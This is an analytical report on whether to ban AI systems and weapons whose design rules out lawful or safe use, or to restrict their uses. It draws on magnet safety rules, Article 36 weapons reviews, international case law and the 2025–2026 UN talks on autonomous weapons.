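# Banning AI systems that cannot be used lawfully or safely versus restricting how AI is used

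## Banning a system and restricting its uses

Governments control dangerous things in two main ways. They can ban a thing because of its design, as they have done by treaty with toys that explode, or they can allow its sale and forbid certain uses. Shops can sell kitchen knives, for example, but threatening a neighbour with one is illegal.

The toy ban comes from a protocol on mines and booby-traps to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The original 1980 text, in the treaty database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forbids booby-traps in the form of harmless-looking portable objects "in all circumstances". The amended version of 1996 is less strict about ordinary landmines. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, explains in *CCW Amended Protocol II* that an army may still lay anti-personnel mines if it marks and protects the minefield, or if the mines destroy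 or disable themselves after a time. Many governments thought these restrictions too weak and negotiated the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

British law also restricts how people use knives and bans some designs outright. The government's guidance, *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*, explains that it is a crime to use a knife in a threatening way, to sell most knives to anyone under 18, or to carry one in public without a good reason such as work. It also lists designs that nobody may sell or possess. Some of these bans are easy to understand, such as those on blades hidden in a lipstick or a phone. The ban on certain machetes over 8 inches long with serrations or extra points is less obvious, since a gardener could presumably clear brambles with one. Parliament banned them anyway, so it must have considered more than whether a knife has any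 innocent use.

For AI, the question is whether to ban a dangerous system or restrict its uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses the key debate in policy on the most capable AI, though they would rather regulate the large developers as companies. Military lawyers face the same choice when they review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as do courts when they decide whether a product has a design defect. AI developers face it when they set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability above which they add safeguards or hold a model back.

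### Three versions of the ban

This report uses *inherent-incompatibility test* to mean a rule that bans a thing because its design, not merely a particular use of it, rules out lawful or safe use. Such a rule can be narrow or broad, depending on how much weight it gives to the thing's good uses.

The narrowest version is the *no-lawful-use test*, under which a regulator bans a thing only if no realistic use of it could comply with the law. The word "realistic" excludes far-fetched uses, so an exploding toy can still be banned even though someone could use it as a paperweight. Under the broader *normal-use test*, a regulator bans a thing if its intended or expected use cannot comply, even if unusual uses could. The broadest version is the *no-adequate-safeguard test*, under which a regulator bans a thing if no feasible design change or condition would reduce the risk to an accepted level,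 even if the thing has good uses.

A little notation makes the differences exact. Let U be the set of realistic uses of a thing. Let A be the uses in U that somebody could carry out lawfully and safely, and N the uses in U that the maker intends or that one would expect. Then:

- No-lawful-use test: ban if A = ∅ (no use is acceptable).
- Normal-use test: ban if N ∩ A = ∅ (no normal use is acceptable).
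- No-adequate-safeguard test: ban if R(s) > r for every safeguard s in S.

In the last line, S is the set of feasible safeguards, including adding none, and r is the accepted level of risk. R(s) is the total expected harm with safeguard s in place. It is the sum, over every use u in U, of how often that use will occur multiplied by the average harm each time.

Anything that fails the no-lawful-use test also fails the normal-use test, because normal uses are a subset of all possible uses. Failing those two tests doesn't imply failing the no-adequate-safeguard test, which depends on the amount of harm. A gadget with no lawful use might do very little harm if hardly anyone wanted one. But suppose people use a mostly harmless product a million times a day and one use in a million kills someone. The product kills about 365 people a year, yet it easily passes the two narrower tests because nearly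 every use is acceptable.

Small high-powered magnets show how the verdict on a single product can change. A person who swallows two or more can be seriously injured or killed, because the magnets pull together inside the gut and damage the tissue caught between them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) describes the typical set as 216 balls, each 5 millimetres across, sold for less than $20. Here is what each test implies for such a set, depending on who buys it.

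| Test | Sold only to laboratories | Sold as a toy for under-14s | Sold as a desk toy for users of 14 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-lawful-use | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Normal-use | allowed | banned | allowed |
| No-adequate-safeguard | allowed | banned | banned |

The top row is the same in every column because the magnetic balls are the same, and a laboratory can use them safely. The normal-use test separates the children's toy from the rest because small children are expected to put toys in their mouths, and an adult building a sculpture at a desk is not. But children and teenagers kept swallowing magnets despite milder measures. Justia's *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Comm'n* (2016) recounts that one seller had already tried age restrictions, warnings and limits on its retailers.

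The bottom row roughly matches American law since October 2022. A toy standard limits the strength of loose magnets in children's toys, and a 2022 rule sets a similar limit for adult amusement products and jewellery. The 2022 rule does not cover magnets sold solely for professional, research or classroom use. The limit is a magnetic strength score of 50, and the common 5-millimetre balls score between 300 and 400.

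"Banned" in the table therefore means banned at that strength. If the product is defined as "magnet sets", it survives the no-adequate-safeguard test because weaker magnets are a feasible design change, but if it is defined as "strong magnet sets", weakening the magnets eliminates the product. The result depends on how the product is defined, and AI systems are much harder to define.

The broad test also demands much more evidence. A seller can defeat a ban under the no-lawful-use test by showing one realistic lawful use. A regulator defending a ban under the no-adequate-safeguard test needs data on how often the harm occurs and how much each alternative would reduce it. The Commission began its work on magnet sets in 2012. A federal appeals court struck down the first rule in 2016 because the data behind it were inadequate, according to Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety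 Commission* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Product Regulators’ Magnet Safety Rule Beats 10th Cir. Challenge* (2025) reported that the same court upheld the second rule in March 2025. The process took thirteen years, even though magnet sets are a small product and the injury they cause is well understood.

### Restricting uses

A *use restriction* leaves the thing available but forbids or sets conditions on particular uses, users or settings. The knife laws include most of the forms a restriction can take. Lawmakers can forbid a purpose, such as threatening someone, or limit the users, as with the ban on sales to under-18s. They can also limit the settings, so that a knife that is legal in the kitchen is illegal in the street. Or they can set no limits in advance and punish the person responsible if someone gets hurt.

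Dean Ball's 2024 essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, separates rules on the *use* of a technology from rules on *conduct*. In his view, fraud is the same offense whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a conduct rule need not mention AI. He illustrates the problem with use rules through the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4o on the day Ball wrote the essay. During the live demonstration, a researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. Ball wondered whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools.

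The wording Ball quotes probably does not ban the assistant itself. It covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and using one to infer emotions in the places it lists. The assistant can stay on sale, but a manager who uses it to infer employees' emotions breaks the rule. Ball has a point about the difficulty of enforcing this, though, because the same question to the same assistant is lawful at home and unlawful at the office, and someone has to notice where it was asked.

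A rule about uses can also turn into a rule about design. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* gives the example of a fraud statute that makes AI developers liable for what their customers do. Developers can comply only by changing how they build their models, even though the statute reads like a rule on conduct.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches in one provision, as the EU recently did. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, a ban that closely matches the normal-use test. Nor may a supplier market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, without significant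 technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second ban resembles the no-adequate-safeguard test, except that the supplier can avoid it by adding the safeguards. Users face only a use restriction, which bars them from using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who makes holiday pictures with a badly safeguarded image generator therefore breaks no rule, though its supplier does. These prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

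### Models, systems and uses

A rule about magnets has a fairly clear object, but a rule about AI could apply to at least three things. An *AI model* is the large set of numbers, called parameters, that training produces. These numbers stay fixed afterwards and determine how the model turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, safeguards and settings through which people use it. A *use* is what a particular person does with the system in a particular place. One model might be part of a chat assistant, a programming tool and a hospital's record-keeping software, which are three systems. If a student asks the assistant to explain a chemical reaction and a criminal asks it to draft a scam email, those are two uses of the same system.

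Whether a rule covers a model or a system also affects who has to obey it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that duties on a model fall on its developer, while duties on a system can reach the companies that build it into products or use it. They collected 52 legal and policy definitions in this area from twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Only the EU separates the two in binding law, so in most other places it is unclear whether a rule applies to training a model, running a system, or both.

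A model is *general-purpose* if it can do many different tasks and developers can build it into many products. The EU's definition requires a model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A model can be general-purpose without being especially powerful. The most capable general-purpose models are usually called frontier models.

General-purpose models are difficult for both approaches because they have so many uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that such a model makes a poor target for regulation, because people can repurpose it across so many domains that rules aimed at the model may miss the places where risk arises. Schwab and colleagues stress that training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that examining a single application won't reveal them. Both observations seem right.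 A general-purpose model has an enormous set A of acceptable uses, and its normal uses include most desk work, so the no-lawful-use and normal-use tests will almost never ban one. A regulator who wants to keep such a model off the market therefore has to argue from the no-adequate-safeguard test.

How the developer releases the model affects that argument. In a *hosted* release, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. In an *open-weight* release, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. The developer then cannot see what people do with their copies or recall them.

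### What each approach gives up

Banning a system removes its good uses along with the bad. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its beneficial ones, and that measures become less targeted the further they are from the end user. For example, a model that is prevented from finding flaws in software cannot help people repair them.

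A use restriction keeps the good uses, but it works only as well as someone can detect and stop the bad ones. Suppose the good uses are worth B, the bad uses do harm H, and a restriction would prevent a share q of that harm without hindering the good uses. A ban that everyone obeys gives up B, while the restriction leaves harm of (1 − q)H, so the ban is better only if (1 − q)H is greater than B. For a kitchen knife, the restriction is better because B is large, H is modest, and the police can prevent a reasonable share of the harm. For an exploding toy, B is about zero, so the ban is better at any q below 1.

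The available evidence on whether breaches of AI prohibitions would be detected is not encouraging. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in their sample, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Of the 127, 56 percent do not say who would notice a breach. Among those that do deal with detection, only 14 percent identify a monitor other than the regulated party. These figures describe legal texts, not what regulators do in practice, so actual enforcement could be better or worse. They also do not favour capability bans, since about half of the use prohibitions name some means of detection, compared with only two fifths of the capability prohibitions. The advantage of a capability rule is that a tester can check what a model is able to do before release, whereas the authorities can act against a misuse only after it has happened.

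The magnets give some idea of how q can collapse. When the Commission checked 69 online sellers of magnet sets from late 2018 again in 2020, nine were still selling them, and 29 new sellers had appeared. An age limit does little when the sellers who should apply it change that quickly. A company that hosts an AI model is far better placed to notice misuse than a market inspector, because every request passes through its computers. With an open-weight model, it is left to whoever comes across the results to notice misuse, and that may be the police or the victim.

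## Legal reviews of weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has a written procedure for choosing between a ban and a restriction on use. The law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that are used unlawfully. The official commentary in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* gives poison as an example of a weapon unlawful in itself, along with any weapon so imprecise that it "would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". A rifle is lawful because a soldier can aim it. A soldier who aims it at a civilian commits a crime, but other soldiers may still use rifles.

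Article 36 of a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states applies this distinction to new weapons. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), armies should never use a weapon if every use of it would break international law, and should accept limits on a weapon if only some uses would.

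One review can therefore end in a ban, conditions or unconditional approval. In the notation of the previous section, N is the set of a thing's normal uses and A is the set of acceptable uses. For a weapon, acceptable uses are those that comply with international law.

- If N ∩ A = ∅, no normal use is lawful, and the state must not acquire the weapon.
- If N ⊆ A, every normal use is lawful, and the reviewers approve the weapon.
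- In all other cases some normal uses are lawful and some are not. The reviewers can approve the weapon on condition that the army keeps to N ∩ A, or they can ask for changes to the design first.

The first line is the normal-use test, and the third usually leads to a use restriction, so military lawyers don't have to choose one approach for all weapons. The ICRC thinks a reviewer's refusal to approve a weapon should bind the defence ministry, since it's hard to justify buying a weapon that the state's own lawyers have found unlawful.

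### The steps of a review

Lawyers usually review a weapon more than once. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes reviews when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon, and when the weapon enters service. If troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers may give their first advice orally and follow it with a fuller opinion. Early reviews save money, because a weapon can take years to develop and a state that finds a legal problem at the end has wasted what it spent. A state that buys a weapon from abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's.

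The lawyers first have to decide whether there is a new weapon to review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that an existing weapon counts as new when someone changes it materially. He says that making a drone lighter to save fuel doesn't require a review, but modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks does. The lawyers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system belongs in the missile's review. A similar question for rules about AI is whether they cover a model or the whole system.

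Reviewers next check whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. Customary law, which binds every state, bans poison, biological and chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A weapon on this list fails the review, however carefully the army plans to use it. Treaties bind only the states that join them, so two countries can review the same anti-personnel mine and reach opposite results. A member of the Ottawa Convention must reject the mine, but the United States never joined, so its lawyers can approve it under the looser 1996 protocol on mines.

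If no specific rule settles the matter, reviewers apply the general rules. Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning more harm to soldiers than is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military aim. The ICRC suggests that reviewers consider the size of the expected wound, the likely death rate and whether a reasonably equipped field hospital could treat the injury. They then weigh these factors against the military advantage. Injury and military advantage have no common unit, so two honest reviewers could disagree.

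The superfluous-injury rule can also forbid some uses of a weapon but not others. Buchan, for example, thinks a reviewer should approve an incendiary weapon, which burns its target, for attacking buildings and empty vehicles but not people. The ICRC's version of the customary rule is slightly looser, since it allows an army to use incendiary weapons against soldiers when no less harmful weapon is feasible.

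Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with weapons that are *indiscriminate by nature*. These include weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, such as a wildly inaccurate rocket. They also include weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, such as a disease released in a barracks, which will spread to the town however accurately the attacker delivered it. To identify such weapons, reviewers need test data, including accuracy, failure rates, the area the weapon covers and the danger it poses to civilians after the fighting has moved on. The draft international rules on autonomous weapons build on the same prohibition, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

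A weapon might pass all of these tests and still seem appalling. Since 1899, treaties on warfare have included the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. The ICRC tells reviewers to check weapons against these principles. Buchan disagrees because he finds too little state practice to support a separate test, and he treats the clause as a guide to interpreting the other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, and I'm not aware of a government that has rejected a weapon on this ground alone. If Buchan is right, public revulsion can stop a weapon only if it leads to a treaty.

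### Normal or expected use

Reviewers apply the general rules to the weapon as the army would normally use it. According to the commentary that the ICRC reproduces, a state "is not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses". Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon in a prohibited way, so if reviewers counted every possible misuse, they would have to reject rifles along with nerve gas. The law instead deals with misuse by holding soldiers and commanders responsible for what they do and, under Article 82 of the Protocol, by requiring armies to have legal advisers available to commanders.

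A weapon's legality also depends on how the army is expected to use it on the battlefield, so reviewers read the doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement that go with it. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass the review simply by declaring a harmless purpose. If an army buys a wide-area rocket for use in open country but its training manuals have crews firing it into towns, firing into towns is an expected use. The ICRC also recommends a new review when evidence emerges about how the weapon performs in practice.

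Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which to use it. This use restriction has a good chance of working, because the army that receives the checklist also owns the vehicle, trains the people who deploy it and can punish those who ignore the rules.

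The arrangement would be much weaker for a product on general sale. An Article 36 reviewer considers what the state's own forces will do, and can leave misuse by thieves and rogue soldiers to the criminal law. A general-purpose AI model may have millions of users whom the developer neither trains nor commands, and much of the worry is about the few who would deliberately misuse it. With that many users, a developer should expect misuse, even if each instance is abnormal.

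### Nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The ICJ (1996) found no treaty or customary rule that specifically outlawed them in general, so it turned to the general rules of IHL. One of these rules, it held, is that states must "never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". This makes more sense as a rule about whether a person using the weapon can direct it at a military target and keep its effects there, because a literal reading would ban even bullets, which cannot distinguish between targets themselves.

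Some governments argued that every use of a nuclear weapon would be indiscriminate, because blast, heat and radiation would spread beyond any military target in space and time. The United Kingdom replied that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. If either example is realistic, the no-lawful-use test would not rule out nuclear weapons.

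The Court accepted neither argument. It observed that the states defending limited use had not specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. But the Court also declined to find an "inherent and total incompatibility" with the law of armed conflict that would make nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Their use seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with that law, but the Court could not conclude with certainty that every use would violate it. The judges also took into account each state's right to survival and the long-standing policy of deterrence. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" with the state's survival at stake.

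The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the President's casting vote decided it (United Nations, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). Three of the seven who voted against it, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, did so because they thought no use of nuclear weapons could be lawful.

A complete answer was hard to reach for two reasons. Judging whether the strike on warships is a realistic lawful use requires predicting how the enemy would respond, which testing the bomb cannot reveal. The Court had also said that the burden of proof had no particular significance, since the nuclear states accepted that IHL bound them. It therefore had no rule for deciding which side should lose when neither had enough evidence.

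The General Assembly had also asked about a whole category of weapons, whereas an Article 36 reviewer would assess one warhead with a known yield, a delivery system and a set of planned targets. The reviewer might well reject a warhead built to destroy cities but hesitate to reject a small one built to sink submarines. As with the magnet sets, much depends on how one defines the product.

### Cluster rockets in Zagreb

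On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces under Milan Martić fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The rockets were unguided and carried cluster warheads, which break open in the air and scatter small bombs. Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* puts the area covered by one rocket at two hectares, or three to four American football fields. Martić said he was retaliating for a Croatian attack and had aimed only at military targets.

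The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him in 2007. Its judges noted that his forces had fired from close to the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, where it could land about a kilometre from the aiming point in any direction. They found the rocket incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance".

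The range mattered because the Orkan's error grows with distance. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers about 314 hectares. If a rocket were equally likely to land anywhere in it, the chance of its two hectares of bomblets covering a particular building would be 2/314, or less than 1 percent. Otherwise they would land somewhere else in a crowded city. The Orkan's main military purpose was to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles, and the same rocket could presumably have been lawful against a column of tanks in empty country.

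The finding therefore concerns a rocket fired from a particular distance at a city, so it is closer to a finding about use than about design. The judges blurred this by then calling the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" without qualification. At an earlier hearing in the case, covered in the ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, the tribunal had observed that no formal provision forbade cluster bombs as such. *Unacceptable risk* (2015), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the Orkan as unsuitable for populated areas, which supports a restriction, but also as an indiscriminate weapon, which supports a ban.

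The appeal judges upheld the Zagreb convictions in October 2008. A few months earlier, governments had adopted a treaty banning most cluster munitions. They would have had little need for it if the Martić judgment had already made these weapons unlawful everywhere.

### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

Diplomats can ban a weapon without first agreeing that existing law condemns it. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, before armies had fielded them on any scale. The ICRC now also lists the ban as customary international law. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It does not cover a laser rangefinder that happens to blind someone, so armies could give up blinding weapons and keep their other lasers.

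Whether blinding lasers were already unlawful under the superfluous-injury rule is difficult to settle, and the protocol banning them made it unnecessary to do so. A supporter of the ban could argue that permanent, untreatable blindness is a worse injury than is needed to take a soldier out of a battle. An opponent could reply that the law allows the enemy to shoot the same soldier dead, and that most people would rather be blind than dead.

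Few states had joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons until concern about landmines revived it, according to McClelland's 2003 article on weapons reviews. The negotiations produced the 1996 protocol on mines, and the Ottawa ban followed in 1997. The Ottawa treaty appealed to existing law. It reaffirmed the superfluous-injury rule, according to the ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, and its preamble also invokes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

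But it's doubtful that the drafters of the landmine ban relied on a finding that every use of a mine was already illegal. Only a year earlier, governments had agreed on rules for laying mines lawfully. The ICRC's list of customary rules still doesn't ban landmines, but it requires armies to take particular care when using them and to remove them or make them harmless afterwards. Between the two agreements, the ICJ wrote that new means of combat had "rendered necessary" bans on particular weapons, without calling into question the older general principles.

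The stronger argument for the ban came from experience. In *Lebanon’s wartime decision to ban anti-personnel mines*, Rizkallah (2026), a brigadier general in the Lebanese Army, traces his country's decision to join the treaty to years of contamination and clearance. He holds that the effects of such weapons cannot be contained "in time, space, or intent". Even if a fenced, mapped and guarded minefield has never hurt a civilian, it can do so later, because guards leave, maps get lost and the mines stay active. On this reasoning, mines meet the no-adequate-safeguard test because they have lawful uses but no feasible precaution will hold up well enough.

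Negotiated bans are weaker than customary rules in that members can leave them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Ottawa Convention in late 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia, while Lebanon was in the process of becoming the 162nd member. The five states that left are still bound by the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons.

### How many states carry out reviews

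Few governments seem to follow the procedure. In 2006 Lawand named six states that had shown the ICRC the instruments setting up their reviews: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and the United Kingdom said they conducted reviews but had not made their instructions available, and Germany had commissioned a manual. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) still found only a very limited number of states with a known formal mechanism. Its compendium describes nine national procedures, including those of New Zealand and Switzerland, which Lawand did not mention. Buchan also counts Israel as a reviewer, which brings the number of states named in these sources to twelve.

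The most recent overall figure for states that review weapons is "fewer than 20", from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that Buchan still relies on in 2026. The United States and Israel review weapons but have not joined the Protocol, so at most about one member in ten is known to do what Article 36 requires. The true number could be higher, because states tend to conduct reviews in secret and some may have procedures they have never announced. A small country that buys only rifles and trucks may also have little to review, though the duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it makes.

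The low count weakens the claim that the duty binds states outside the treaty. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to ensure respect for IHL. He reasons that a state cannot do so without checking its weapons before it fields them, even if it does not have to check them at each earlier stage.

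Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the reviews that do take place. Governments need not publish the findings and often classify them, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons reviews have stopped or how many of their conditions commanders have ignored. In most countries that have a review mechanism, the reviewers answer to the defence ministry, which is also seeking the weapon.

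## Autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully

Many states want an international agreement on autonomous weapons, in addition to national weapons reviews. These weapons find and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Suppose an army has a drone that circles over an area, searches for the heat of vehicle engines and dives onto the first vehicle it finds. It cannot tell an army truck from a school bus. It might hit only lawful targets over a desert where only enemy vehicles move, but over a town it would eventually hit a civilian vehicle.

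Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as booby-traps and blinding lasers. In 2016 its members decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The two-tier proposal that has gained the most support there would ban autonomous weapons that inherently cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest, mostly by restricting how they are used.

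### The December 2025 text

The fullest public version of the two tiers is the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December. Its third part, Box III, contains the main rules. The table shows how four of them would apply to the heat-seeking drone.

| Clause | Rule | Closest test | The drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| III(1) | Never use a weapon that is incapable of lawful use | No-lawful-use, or normal-use on a looser reading | Allowed |
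| III(2) | Do not use a weapon where its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Use restriction | Allowed over the desert, forbidden over the town |
| III(4) | Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer a weapon that cannot be used lawfully | Same as III(1), but applied earlier | A factory may build it |
| III(7) | Limit targets, time, area and number of attacks, and keep a way to switch the weapon off | Use restriction with some design requirements | Allowed within those limits |

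Clause III(1) covers weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Read literally, this is the no-lawful-use test, and the drone passes because it could be used lawfully in a desert. But the sentence also lists weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury" and weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate". Those phrases come from existing law, which reviewers apply to a weapon's normal use. The word "otherwise" connects the "incapable" category to these two, which suggests that all three should work the same way. On that reading, an army that bought the drone only to fly it over towns would break the rule, even though somebody else could use it lawfully in a desert. The drafters did not settle which reading applies, and the choice makes a large difference to how many weapons the first tier would cover.

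Clause III(2) depends on "the circumstances of their use", so it can forbid a weapon in one place and allow it in another. It could amount to a ban only if nobody can predict the weapon's effects anywhere, as with a drone whose software behaves erratically even in the desert.

Clause III(4) would prohibit a state from making or selling a weapon, even before anyone fires it. An exception taken from the Convention on Cluster Munitions would let a state keep the smallest number it needs for training and developing countermeasures, provided it destroys them afterwards. Acheson (2026) criticised this exception in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The exception makes sense for cluster bombs because clearance teams need real ones to practise on. The need is less obvious for an autonomous weapon that no army could lawfully fire, though engineers who build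 jammers would probably want some.

Clause III(7) lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over the weapon. Most concern how the weapon is used. Commanders should restrict the drone to certain targets, a defined area and a set number of attacks, and a person should assess the legal obligations. Two concern its design. The software should not significantly change the mission's limits, for example by learning in flight, without human intervention, and there should be a way to deactivate the weapon in time. These are the sort of safeguards relevant to the no-adequate-safeguard test, but the clause doesn't ban a weapon that lacks them, so a state could ignore every measure and still keep the drone if it obeyed the other rules.

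### What changed by September 2026

The official adoption date of the group's final report is 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suspended the last open session until 7:30 that evening and proposed that delegates "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

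The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. In den Bosch put on record that the designers' purpose does not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or primary function. So a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by calling its drone a reconnaissance aircraft if the drone can also pick targets and kill people by itself. This definition is stricter than much product law, which often depends on the supplier's declared purpose.

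Other parts became weaker. Human Rights Watch found that the final version dropped references to design and development, which the December text had covered in every prohibition and requirement. It also dropped the mention of ethical considerations and narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL alone. The final version also left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which had been added between the December text and the July draft. The ICRC had wanted states to keep the paragraph containing them because, together with the rule on anticipating effects, it put the ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice.

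Of these losses, predictability and reliability may matter most, because they can be tested. A tester can fly the drone a hundred times under the same conditions and count how often it picks the right target. Whether a weapon "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" is a legal conclusion, and a government that wants the weapon can usually argue that it can be used lawfully, though reliability figures would make that harder.

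Russia and the United States pressed for the cuts. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes about fifteen hours of amendments in a closed room, with around ten lawyers in each of the two delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays the Post, reports that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest December wording was in III(7), which called for a person to assess the legal obligations.

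The duty to conduct legal reviews seems to have become firmer, at least in its wording. In December, the wording was that states "should" conduct them. By the afternoon of 4 September, delegates had agreed on "must", judging by the statement that Türkiye read into the record. But Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36, added that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. It also denied that the text created any new legal obligations.

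### The ICRC's proposal to ban weapons that target people

The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations but wants any treaty to go further. It proposed banning the development or use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which also attacks whoever sets it off.

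One of the ICRC's reasons is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL, because the people in front of it may be civilians or wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also warns that police forces might adopt the weapons, though human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals could acquire and modify them.

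These reasons go beyond the first tier of the December text. A weapon that carries a significant risk of violations may still have lawful uses, and the worry about criminals concerns misuse, which Article 36 reviewers mostly leave out. The ICRC is in effect applying the no-adequate-safeguard test to a whole category of weapons. It also makes an ethical argument. The principle in the title of its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

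The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons aimed at objects rather than ban them. States could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers, and it may be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it. An earlier draft contained a similar limit, but it was gone by July.

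### The argument that autonomy alone makes no weapon unlawful

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, set out the opposing position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He treated the lawfulness of a weapon separately from the lawfulness of a particular use, as Article 36 reviewers do. He argued that even a system that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful where there are none, such as in remote desert or on the high seas away from shipping routes. If commanders send it into a city, that use is unlawful, and the law already provides for punishing them.

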